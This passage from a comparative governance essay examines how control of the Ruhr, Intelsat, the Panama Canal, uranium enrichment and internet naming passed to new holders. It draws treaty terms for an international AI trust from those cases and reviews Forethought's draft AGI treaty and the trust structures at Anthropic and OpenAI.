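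CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* argues from cases like this that applicants can win a ruling and still not get the domain. That criticism is a little too harsh. Courts often send a bad decision back to the body that made it, and three arbitrators are poorly placed to choose who should run a domain. The delay is harder to defend, because Verisign and Afilias could afford years of litigation, but a small applicant would probably have had to give up.

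### Does ICANN answer mainly to the domain industry?

Some domain owners argue that it does, because registries and domain sellers pay the fees that make up most of its income and are prominent in the groups that supervise it. When the Empowered Community first acted, in 2017, the representative of the generic domains' organisation worked for GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names.

Such personal ties matter less than the industry's position inside the groups, because representatives can only pass on what their groups have decided. Registries and domain sellers make up half of the generic domains' council, so they can stop that group from supporting a director's removal, but they cannot make the other four groups act.

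ICANN answers that anyone it harms can hold it to its bylaws. In its defence in the second .web case, it told the arbitrators that it has several accountability mechanisms to keep it responsive to the internet community. It can also point to .org, where it refused a deal that industry insiders wanted. But the removal of the price caps supports the critics, because it benefited registries at the expense of millions of domain owners, most of whom don't take part in ICANN. Those owners got their way over .org only after they organised a worldwide protest and a state official took up their cause.

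### The African address registry

The checks designed in 2016 apply to ICANN but not to the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses. One of these, AFRINIC, broke down. It is the registry for Africa and a company in Mauritius. In 2021 it tried to take back millions of addresses from one of its members, Cloud Innovation, which responded with a series of lawsuits. By 2025 AFRINIC had no board or chief executive, and a receiver appointed by the Mauritian courts was running it.

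The receiver held an election in June 2025, but it failed amid disputes over who could vote on behalf of members. ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) describes a complicated process in which members needed notarised statements to vote online. ICANN publicly questioned the fairness of the process and then asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius to order a new nominations committee. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) concluded that the underlying dispute was over control of the new board. In a letter that July, ICANN's president warned members about signing documents that could give others control of their votes (Lindqvist (2025)).

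ICANN had good reason to intervene, since no other registry was responsible for Africa's addresses. But it also had an interest in the outcome. It was asking a court to change how candidates were chosen for AFRINIC's board, and AFRINIC helps supervise ICANN as one of the five registries that share the address organisation's vote in the Empowered Community.

Members elected a new board on 12 September 2025, and the board chose Adewale Adedokun as chairman, according to AFRINIC's *Board Announcement*. In place of a chief executive, the board set up an interim management committee (AFRINIC). BTW Media's *The Clean Restart Fallacy in AFRINIC Reform* notes that in March 2026 the board was still dealing with lawsuits, looking for a chief executive and waiting for the court to discharge the receiver. In a vote in Nairobi later that year, members filled seats on a governance committee and chose two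 representatives for the council that speaks for the registries within ICANN (AFRINIC, 2026).

A national court and the receiver it appointed kept AFRINIC in existence and got it a new board. Independent review could not have helped, because it does not cover address numbers.

### Governments since the transfer

In December 2025, the United Nations completed a twenty-year review of its internet summit, which gave governments a scheduled chance to reconsider who should run the internet's central records. They left the work with ICANN. The General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 17 December, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, the Internet Society welcomed the text's support for shared governance and the decision to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent.

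The old disagreement continued at the meeting, where Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* records tension between countries that favoured multistakeholder governance and those that emphasised state sovereignty. The next high-level review is due in 2035. This review's outcome modestly supports NTIA's 2016 argument that giving up its role would weaken the case for a UN takeover, but nobody can tell whether the review would have gone worse if an American agency had still been approving changes to the root.

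The United States had made no known attempt to take back its role by December 2026. In April, NTIA (2026) invited bids to run .us, but that is the country's own domain and gives no control over the root. A commentator in CircleID thought the Trump administration disliked ICANN, and quoted Stephen Miller, a Trump adviser, who in 2016 had credited American oversight with keeping the internet free of government censorship. The contract that gave NTIA its influence has expired, so the government would need ICANN's agreement or a new law to take the role back.

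## Did these handovers broaden accountability or only privatize control?

Each of these handovers gave a say to somebody who had lacked one, and most also took a say away from somebody else. The table gives the answers to the four accountability questions for the holder before and after each handover. Intelsat has three rows because it changed hands twice.

| Holder | Who can see | Who can object and get an answer | Who can replace it | Who gains |
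|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr, to 1953: Allied Authority | Seven governments, which had seats on its Council | Germany, but its accusers judged the case | The three occupying powers, which could end the agreement | Neighbouring steelmakers, which got a guaranteed share of the coal |
| Ruhr, after: Coal and Steel Community | Six governments and, after its members complained, the Assembly | Governments and companies, through a court | The six governments, which chose most of the executive | Producers and buyers in all six countries, under equal rules |
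| Intelsat, to 1973: run by COMSAT | Committee members, who could inspect the accounts | Committee members, who could block some decisions | Nobody, without changing the treaty | Signatories by quota, above all COMSAT |
| Intelsat, 1973 to 2001: run by its members | Member states and signatories, which sat in its meetings | Every member state, with one vote in the Assembly | The Board and Assembly, which chose the Director General | Signatories, by use, and remote users, through uniform prices |
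| Intelsat, from 2001: company | Owners and regulators, but often not its treaty supervisor | Customers and rivals, in ordinary courts | Shareholders, who choose the directors | Shareholders, who keep the profits |
| Panama Canal, to 1999: US agency | Both governments, through seats on the board | Panama, by consultation, with arbitration only if both agreed | The United States, which appointed every director | Shippers, because tolls only covered costs |
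| Panama Canal, after: Panamanian agency | Panama's legislature, which examines the budget | Panama's legislature, while foreign users have no treaty tribunal | Panama's president and legislature, slowly, because directors serve nine years | Panama's treasury, which receives the surplus |
| Enrichment, to 1998: state corporation | Federal officials, because the government owned it | Congress and federal agencies, which set its task | The president, who appointed the board | The Treasury, as sole owner |
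| Enrichment, after: company | Shareholders, while officials lacked data to test its claims | Customers, by buying elsewhere, and regulators, through its certificate | Shareholders, who choose the directors | Shareholders, through dividends and buybacks |
| Internet naming, to 2016: NTIA over ICANN | NTIA, which published few of its judgements | Applicants, but ICANN treated review rulings as advice | NTIA, which could give the work to somebody else | Registries and domain sellers, from fees |
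| Internet naming, after: ICANN and its community | Anyone, from monthly performance reports | Anyone harmed, through binding review | Five groups within ICANN, if enough of them agree | The same businesses, because the transfer left fees alone |

### Who gained a say

Accountability grew when control of the Ruhr passed from the Authority to the Coal and Steel Community, even though fewer governments took part. Seven had sat on the Authority's Council, and six joined the Community, since Britain and the United States dropped out and Italy came in. German mine owners could take the new executive to court, and its rules applied to Germany and also to the countries that had been controlling the Ruhr and now joined the Community.

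Intelsat in 1973 is the clearest case of a handover that broadened accountability. COMSAT had held a majority that nobody could outvote. Its share was now capped, and every member state got a vote in the Assembly. Frieden (1996), in *Privatization of Satellite Cooperatives*, notes that a poor country could become a part-owner with as little as 0.05 per cent of the investment. But this was accountability to governments and their telephone companies, not to callers. According to a White House paper, Intelsat did not have to publish its charges widely. Customers could not easily find out how much of the price of an expensive international call was due to the satellite and how much to the national telephone monopoly that resold its capacity.

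The Panama Canal handover didn't privatize control, and it didn't clearly broaden accountability either. One government's agency replaced another's, and the number of nations with seats on the board fell from two to one. Panamanians, whose land the canal crosses, gained the power to decide how it is run. Shippers had no vote before or after, and tolls were no longer set only to cover costs. Grant and Keohane's participation model, which gives a voice to everyone affected, supports both groups' claims without ranking them.

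When shareholders took over USEC's enrichment business in 1998 and Intelsat in 2001, they gained both the power to replace the managers and the right to the profits. The right to object did not change in the same way. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) explains that Intelsat's legal immunity had prevented courts from hearing suits against it, compelling its staff to testify or enforcing judgments against its property. Ending that immunity was a gain for anyone who could afford a lawsuit. The enrichment sale brought no comparable gain, and officials who had worked for USEC's owner now had to ask the company for data.

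### What defenders of privatization can claim

Customers can discipline a supplier by voting on its decisions or by leaving. Votes mattered most when Intelsat's customers had nowhere else to go. By 2000, as Katkin reports, more than 200 commercial satellites were in geostationary orbit, and Intelsat owned 19 of them. By 2005, almost every populated place was within reach of at least six satellites. A small country that disliked Intelsat's terms could therefore threaten to buy elsewhere, which might be worth more than one vote among nearly 150.

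Privatization also promised faster decisions. Some of Intelsat's required negotiations among 143 members, as its Director General told Congress in 1998.

Defenders can also argue that the lost votes had not served the public very well. GAO observes in *Competition in International Satellite Communications* that many signatories were also the regulators who decided which rival satellite systems could enter their countries. Frieden, who opposed privatization, reports that Intelsat and Inmarsat built up large surpluses and paid signatories above-market returns on their capital, although their rules called for lower charges. Members could also use their votes to keep others out. China appears to have used its influence to keep Taiwan from ever joining Intelsat, according to a Taiwanese academic whom Katkin interviewed, and privatization removed that obstacle.

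Katkin concludes that the risks to worldwide service were remote. His article is more thorough than GAO's 2004 interviews, but he advised GAO on that study, so the two are not fully independent.

### What poorer states lost

Frieden's objection starts from the fact that a satellite is very expensive to launch but can then serve one more ground station for almost nothing. Each new station also lets everyone already on the network reach more places. A company that considers only its own revenue ignores this benefit, and may charge a remote country so much that it makes few calls. A commercial seller would normally charge the most to customers with the fewest alternatives, and Intelsat's uniform prices worked against this.

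Frieden expected businesses and television viewers to receive most of the gains from privatization. PanAmSat, Intelsat's leading private competitor, earned about 83 per cent of its $246.9 million revenue in 1996 from broadcasting. Long-distance telephone service brought in only $1.2 million in the first nine months of that year. Frieden also thought Intelsat could cut staff and overheads, and make decisions faster, without being sold.

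The lifeline contracts addressed part of this objection. They held prices at their level before privatization, and 69 countries qualified because they had low incomes or few telephones. But frozen prices gave poor countries no share of later savings, unlike the old uniform price. The income limit was also low, at about $755 per person when the world average was $5,170. Bolivia and Kiribati were slightly above it, so they could qualify only if they had very few telephones or no other affordable supplier.

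Katkin acknowledges these gaps but relies partly on an FCC rule that required certain prices to fall by at least 4 per cent a year. He concludes that lifeline users' rates had to fall at that pace. But the rule he describes covered only telephone capacity on routes to and from the United States that no other carrier served, so it did not apply to calls between two African countries.

None of these studies compares what poor countries paid before and after 2001, so they don't show whether those countries ended up worse off. But the timing supports the critics. PanAmSat and the fibre-optic cables were competing with Intelsat more than a decade before the sale, so privatization does not explain most of the competition. Countries did lose their votes because of it. This probably mattered little to countries with several suppliers, but those with only one had to rely on a contract and on the treaty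 body that supervised it.

The enrichment sale supports the defenders even less. The fall in world prices weakened the company and was not its achievement. The company also made decisions quickly, including one to stop enriching uranium at one of the country's two plants.

### Weak supervisors and satisfied insiders

ITSO, Intelsat's treaty supervisor, has partly accepted its critics' description. Its *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) describes moving from a mainly "supervisory" relationship to a "more cooperative and collaborative" one as ITSO's greatest opportunity, and suggests that ITSO could be "a major asset for the operator". A supervisor that survives by being useful to a company will find it hard to accuse that company of anything. In defence of this approach, the Director General could point to Eutelsat IGO, the similar European body, which has a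 friendly relationship with its operator and has amended their agreement seven times since 2001, whereas ITSO had spent six years arguing with Intelsat and gained very little.

Critics charge that the domain industry has captured ICANN, and the best evidence on this comes from surveys. *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) found that ICANN's legitimacy ratings often matched, and sometimes exceeded, those of other global bodies, including intergovernmental ones. Average ratings were similar across sectors, regions and social groups. If the industry had simply taken over, we would expect businesses to trust ICANN much more than civil society does.

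But people can think an institution legitimate without being able to correct it. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* draws on 467 participants, who represent the people taking part in ICANN, not the millions who own domain names, and people who distrust ICANN are less likely to volunteer for its committees. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, found no relationship between how unequal participants thought ICANN was and how legitimate they considered it. They infer that its policy elites may favour greater equality in principle but are unlikely to put it first. Their 2021 study concluded that the legitimacy of multistakeholder governance "remains somewhat tenuous", which CircleID (2023) found concerning.

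Drazek was more optimistic about five years after the transfer. He wrote that the community had not yet needed any of its new powers, and credited the careful design of the reforms. He was slightly wrong about the powers, because the five groups had approved a bylaw change in 2017. The failed petitions of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the powers are also hard to use.

ICANN's transfer privatized control but also broadened accountability, because it gave people outside the American government rights they can enforce. The new accountability is mainly to people with the time or money to take part.

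### Why some transfers happened on time and lasted

A fixed date worked for the Panama Canal, where the American right to operate it expired. It failed for internet naming, where the Commerce Department's power over the root did not expire. A date seems to bind the old holder only if doing nothing means losing control. A penalty is a poor substitute when it hurts customers, as Congress found when it repeatedly postponed Intelsat's share offering.

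In the Ruhr, the Allied controls stopped only as the High Authority became ready to take over, which shows the value of building a successor first. But having a successor does not make the old holder leave, since ICANN existed for eighteen years before NTIA gave up its role. The successor also does not have to be running beforehand. Katkin describes Intelsat's new parent company as an empty shell until 7:59:59 p.m. on 18 July 2001, when it received the satellites and became a working business. The treaty amendments that turned the old organisation into a supervisor took effect only on 30 November 2004, once enough countries had ratified them. The satellites kept working through those three years, probably because the whole business had moved at once.

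Outside pressure seems to have worked when it came from people whose cooperation the old holder needed. After the riots of 1964, it helped persuade the United States to negotiate over the Panama Canal, which Panamanians could have sabotaged. The organisations behind the Montevideo Statement of 2013 had similar leverage because they ran much of the internet's core. Pressure failed in January 1985, when Intelsat's members adopted a resolution urging one another not to join rival systems between the United States and Europe. All 109 members except the United States supported it, but American regulators authorised such a system soon afterwards, and the other members had no practical way to stop it.

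The most convincing explanation for Panama's smooth takeover is that the two countries had already run the canal together, since most of the pilots had qualified under the American agency. The enrichment business went bankrupt even though it kept the same chief executive through the sale and had already operated as a separate corporation for five years. Experienced staff can keep a sound operation going, but they could not make old plants that used so much electricity competitive.

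The last factor is who paid the supervisor. ITSO struggled to do its job after Intelsat stopped paying in 2019. Some member states gave about $111,000 in 2021 and 2022 to keep it open, and nobody had repaid them by February 2026, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026). Advanced Television's *Intelsat rejects ITSO claim* (2020) reports that Intelsat pointed to the more than $800,000 ITSO had accumulated in reserves, but ITSO needed reserves to survive this kind of dispute.

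Inmarsat's supervisor, IMSO, is the counterexample, since operators that need approval to sell distress services have always paid for it. Being paid by the supervised company is therefore a weakness mainly when the company needs nothing from the supervisor. SES, Intelsat's new owner, has agreed to pay ITSO $1.2 million a year until mid-2028, which covers supervision but adds nothing to the fund ITSO would use to take SES to arbitration. That fund began with $500,000 and ran out in the dispute with Intelsat, and ITSO sees no clear legal basis for demanding more.

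### What else could explain the results

Markets changed during these transfers and would have changed under any owner. In 1996, cables already carried three times as much American international telephone traffic as satellites, excluding calls to Canada and Mexico, according to FCC figures that Katkin quotes. Cheaper calls after 2001 are therefore weak evidence about who should own satellites. The enrichment sale is hard to judge for the same reason, because a glut of uranium would have hurt a public corporation too. Panama's higher canal revenue partly reflects larger ships and new locks.

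The end of the Cold War is harder to separate from the results. It removed an American reason to support cheap satellite service for poor countries, and it produced the Russian warhead uranium that competed with USEC's own product. It also coincided with a fashion for selling state businesses. Frieden wrote in 1996 that the "cachet of privatization", along with support from almost every interested party, made some sale of Intelsat inevitable. The enrichment sale, the plan to privatize internet naming and Intelsat's decision to become a company all date from 1998 and 1999. The same political mood may have produced all three, which would make them weaker evidence than three independent decisions.

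The choice of cases also matters. It leaves out holders who never gave up control, and in every case the United States was either the old holder or the most powerful of several. It had a legislature that could block a transfer, courts that could hear objections, and allies whose goodwill it usually wanted. A government without those constraints might ignore a fixed date that the United States respected, and none of these five cases tests whether it would.

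## What an AI trust could take from these handovers

Two papers from Forethought apply part of this history directly to AI. Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat notes that people who plan an international AGI project usually look to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. It suggests Intelsat as a complement to those models, partly because AGI's main uses will probably be commercial. It adds that Intelsat went from an American law to a signed international agreement in only two years, and recommends copying its small group of founders, weighted votes and interim terms.

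The report deals mainly with Intelsat's early years and covers its 2001 privatization in a few lines, which is reasonable for a paper about how to start a project. But an AI trust also has to end, and Intelsat's founders gave little thought to how it would end.

### Who could end the interim arrangement

Forethought's draft treaty of January 2026 would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside a joint project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked members.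 Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, and companies would have none.

The United States has 52 per cent of the vote, so it could make most decisions alone, since they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need two-thirds, so the United States could also block any amendment that replaced the interim terms. The other holders could write a new treaty instead, but it would bind only the states that signed it.

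The two-thirds rule should also stop the United States from making major decisions alone, but that depends on which shares count towards the total, which the draft does not specify.

| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0 |
| All except the 10 per cent for countries in good standing | 57.8 |
| All except the 23 per cent open to buyers | 67.5 |
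| The founders' shares only | 77.6 |

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting points, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. Companies would need to buy at least 22 of the 23 points, which may be unlikely, but the same result could arise on the first day because the points go on sale in stages and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. The United States would then start with 67.5 per cent of the votes and keep its two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one point. During that time it could amend the treaty, including the deadline for replacing it.

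The reserved 10 per cent may not carry votes either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment get a seat on the board, and even India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 per cent from the reserve if every country were in good standing. If the reserve carried no votes, the United States would keep its two-thirds until other countries had bought more than 11 points.

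In the main text of Forethought's note, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The draft treaty omits this safeguard. Adding it would stop the United States from acting alone, but the country would keep its veto, which comes from its share of votes.

Forethought gives the United States a majority to make its plan feasible, reasoning that the most likely alternative is American dominance with no international project. It also calls the plan's details "almost certainly off-base". Both points are fair, but a majority over daily business and a veto over the project's ending are separate concessions, so allies could accept the majority and still bargain over the veto.

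### The promise of 1964 and the promise in the draft

The draft's promise looks firmer than Intelsat's. Under the draft, definitive arrangements "will be made" by the deadline, whereas Intelsat's parties undertook in 1964 only to "seek to ensure" that lasting terms would take effect by 1970. But the draft doesn't set out what happens if the talks fail. A project with running data centres and paying customers would probably continue under its existing terms, as Intelsat did for three years after its target date. The United States would keep its majority in the meantime, so it would lose nothing by letting the talks drag on.

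The draft is weaker than the 1964 agreement in that it sets no dates for an interim report or conference. It also leaves room for argument about when the five years begin. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived, and the United States could choose its members alone because that choice is not on the list of major decisions. The fixed date of 2045 limits the possible delay, but it is 19 years away.

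Intelsat's American majority ended partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the Europeans could afford to wait. Forethought thinks the United States might again trade later influence for control over early choices, but may be less willing to if its dominance is growing. America's allies are in a strong position now because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips. Forethought notes that this could change if the United States develops its own industry, or once it owns enough chips to build AGI. If that is right, the allies should settle how American control will end before they join, which the Europeans did not do in 1964.

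### Bodies that already hold AI companies in trust

Two leading AI companies already have bodies that are supposed to hold them to a public purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sold shares to the public in November 2026, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with up to five trustees. According to Anthropic's securities filing, *Form S-1* (2026), the trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders, with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, can elect the other three (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees choose new trustees themselves, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

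A committee of the board can reject the trust's choice of director for one of its four seats, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and let employees decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The trust therefore has a free choice over only three of the seven board seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting its president, one of the founders, on that committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That power could be a useful check on bad trustees, but the people who hold it work for the company that the trust is supposed to restrain.

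Accounts have long differed on who could abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abrogate it on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. That October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The writer inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic included that agreement among the exhibits to its October filing, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest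 on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The trust's stock has no expiry date, but the filing allows for it to cease to exist one day, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", KSL reports. If somebody with no commitment to the company's mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

The founders' voting power, by contrast, has a sunset clause. It ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to their joint company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The founders' power ends without a further vote, like the American right to operate the Panama Canal, though the founders can delay the end by staying in the joint company. The trust has no deadline for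 giving up control, so it is closer to a permanent guardian than to an interim one.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business on terms that OpenAI agreed with state attorneys general in October 2025. One critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to make a public share sale easier. They could refuse, but requiring an outside supervisor's approval protects the public only if the supervisor is willing to say no. California's attorney general opposed the sale of .org, whereas Congress postponed Intelsat's deadline every time it approached.

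### Copies, growing power and mistakes that cannot be undone

When the United States handed the canal to Panama at noon on 31 December 1999, it could not also keep it. But a trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who has held the file may secretly keep a copy. A clear moment of transfer is therefore much weaker evidence that control of an AI model has passed. Forethought proposes, if technically feasible, encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that two-thirds of the members would have to cooperate to unlock the model. This would make theft harder, but a computer needs the weights in usable form to run the model, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

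The internet's root zone is a closer precedent, because anyone could copy that file too. Control over it depended on which version the server operators accepted. The comparison is limited, because a copied model works for whoever has it, while a rival root file is useless if nobody consults it. Still, the root zone suggests that a handover of AI should also include assets that are harder to copy than the weights, such as data centres, chip supplies and legal permission to train and sell models. A new holder with these can train better models, and the old copy will lose value. This protection fails if the copy is capable enough to help its owner build a successor.

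A second difference is that the country in control of AI may grow stronger while it prepares to hand it over. Intelsat's members tied votes to use of the system, so the American share fell for decades without another negotiation. The same formula could increase the leading country's share of an AI trust if that country used AI the most. Panama's twenty-year timetable is also a poor model, because an AGI project might make the country holding it more powerful every year, which the canal did not do for the United States. Forethought asks whether members could enforce their agreement against one that had gained a decisive advantage, but leaves the answer to future work. Its later draft would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres, which would help only until somebody disabled them or moved the model elsewhere.

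An AI trust could copy how Panamanians were prepared to take over the canal, though not the timetable. They held board seats and trained as pilots while the Americans were still in charge. Members of an AI trust could likewise insist on inspection rights, staff posts and their own computing power before AGI exists, while they can still bargain for them.

Finally, many of the mistakes in the five cases could be repaired. The United States sold its enrichment business and is now paying for a new plant. A court got AFRINIC a new board. But if a trust publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons, it cannot recall them. Giving control to a holder that will never give it up could be just as permanent. Automatic deadlines are therefore more dangerous for AI than they were for the canal. Letting the holder decide when a transfer is safe is also dangerous, because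 that is how the Commerce Department kept the root for eighteen years. Founders can address both dangers by setting a date for changing who makes the decisions, but no date for publishing the weights.

### Terms for a founding document

**The trust's authority would end on a named date that the largest holder could not move.** No vote would be needed to end it. The other founders could extend it once, for a year, if six of the eight agreed. The model is the American right to run the Panama Canal, which expired in the same way. The date might fall during a crisis, and the extension would be enough only for a short one. The United States might also refuse to sign, but its allies would then at least learn before joining that it did not intend to leave.

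**The treaty could set a default in case the talks fail.** New voting shares, written into the treaty at the start, would take effect on the deadline. Founders could use Intelsat's 1971 cap of 40 per cent if they also adopted its alternative route, by which nearly all the governors together could outvote the largest. Otherwise the cap would have to be below one-third, because under a two-thirds rule a member with 40 per cent can block everything. One objection, drawn from the Coal and Steel Community, is that any government that liked the default would have a reason to make the talks fail. Founders can reduce this problem by choosing a default that no large member prefers, but they will have to guess what members will want years later.

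**An AI trust could limit each member's votes from the first day.** No member could cast two-thirds of the votes on a major decision, no matter how many shares were unsold or held by companies, and six of the nine founders would also have to agree. The drafters of 1964 calculated the American majority to within a fraction of a percentage point, and other members of an AI trust should be as careful. More vetoes would slow the project, which could be dangerous if it had to react quickly. The treaty could therefore let a smaller group pause a training run or a deployment, but keep the high threshold for starting one.

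If the deadline depends on the arrival of AGI, the founders should appoint an independent committee before the project begins to decide whether AGI has arrived, with no country choosing most of its members. The committee would publish its reasons every year. The Commerce Department decided whether ICANN was ready without such an outside judge. Experts may disagree about AGI or come under pressure from their governments, so the treaty still needs a fixed final date, preferably well before 2045.

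**Early training for the next holder.** The next holder's staff would work inside the project from the start and take over each function when they were ready, no later than a set date. The precedents are the canal's pilots and the staged closing of the Ruhr Authority. But each additional foreign employee is another person who might leak the weights. Forethought limits the founders partly to countries that already share intelligence, which reduces this risk but leaves most of the world without trained people.

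The old holder would open its large data centres to inspectors for some years after the handover, under the same rules as every other member. The Coal and Steel Community's inspectors could examine French companies as well as German ones, which helped Germany to accept them. Inspectors cannot prove that nobody has hidden a copy of the model, but they have a better chance of noticing the large amounts of computing power needed to run it for millions of users or train its successor.

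**A supervisor that the operator needs.** The residual supervisor would have to approve each new large training run, and the operator would pay several years of the supervisor's budget in advance. Inmarsat's supervisor got paid because it had a similar approval power. A threat to refuse the next training run would also be more credible than the threat to revoke Intelsat's licences, because existing services would keep working. Governments might still press the supervisor to approve a run if they feared that a rival country was catching up.

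**An AI trust could require a separate vote for every release of weights.** No deadline, sale or failed negotiation could then release them automatically. ICANN was able to stop the sale of .org because its contract required consent in advance. A power to refuse can also protect a monopoly, since the holder can always claim that a release would be dangerous. The trust should have to publish its reasons for each refusal and let an outside panel review them.

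The former holder would keep only the powers listed in the treaty, for a fixed number of years, and a tribunal named in the treaty would settle disputes about them. The Panama Canal's Neutrality Treaty has neither an end date nor a tribunal. A tribunal could not stop an army and might be too slow in an emergency caused by AI, but it could still rule afterwards on whether the former holder had to withdraw.

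**An AI trust could give outside countries a fixed share of the project's income**, with a claim that survives a sale. Intelsat's former members had no claim on the billions that the company received for clearing its frequencies. Forethought's draft reserves equity for outsiders, but it lets the project's members take away a country's good standing, and the income with it, by a major vote. Forethought wants payments to depend on good behaviour so that outsiders have a reason not to steal models or race to build their own. A compromise would be to let an independent panel, rather than the members, decide when a country had lost its claim.
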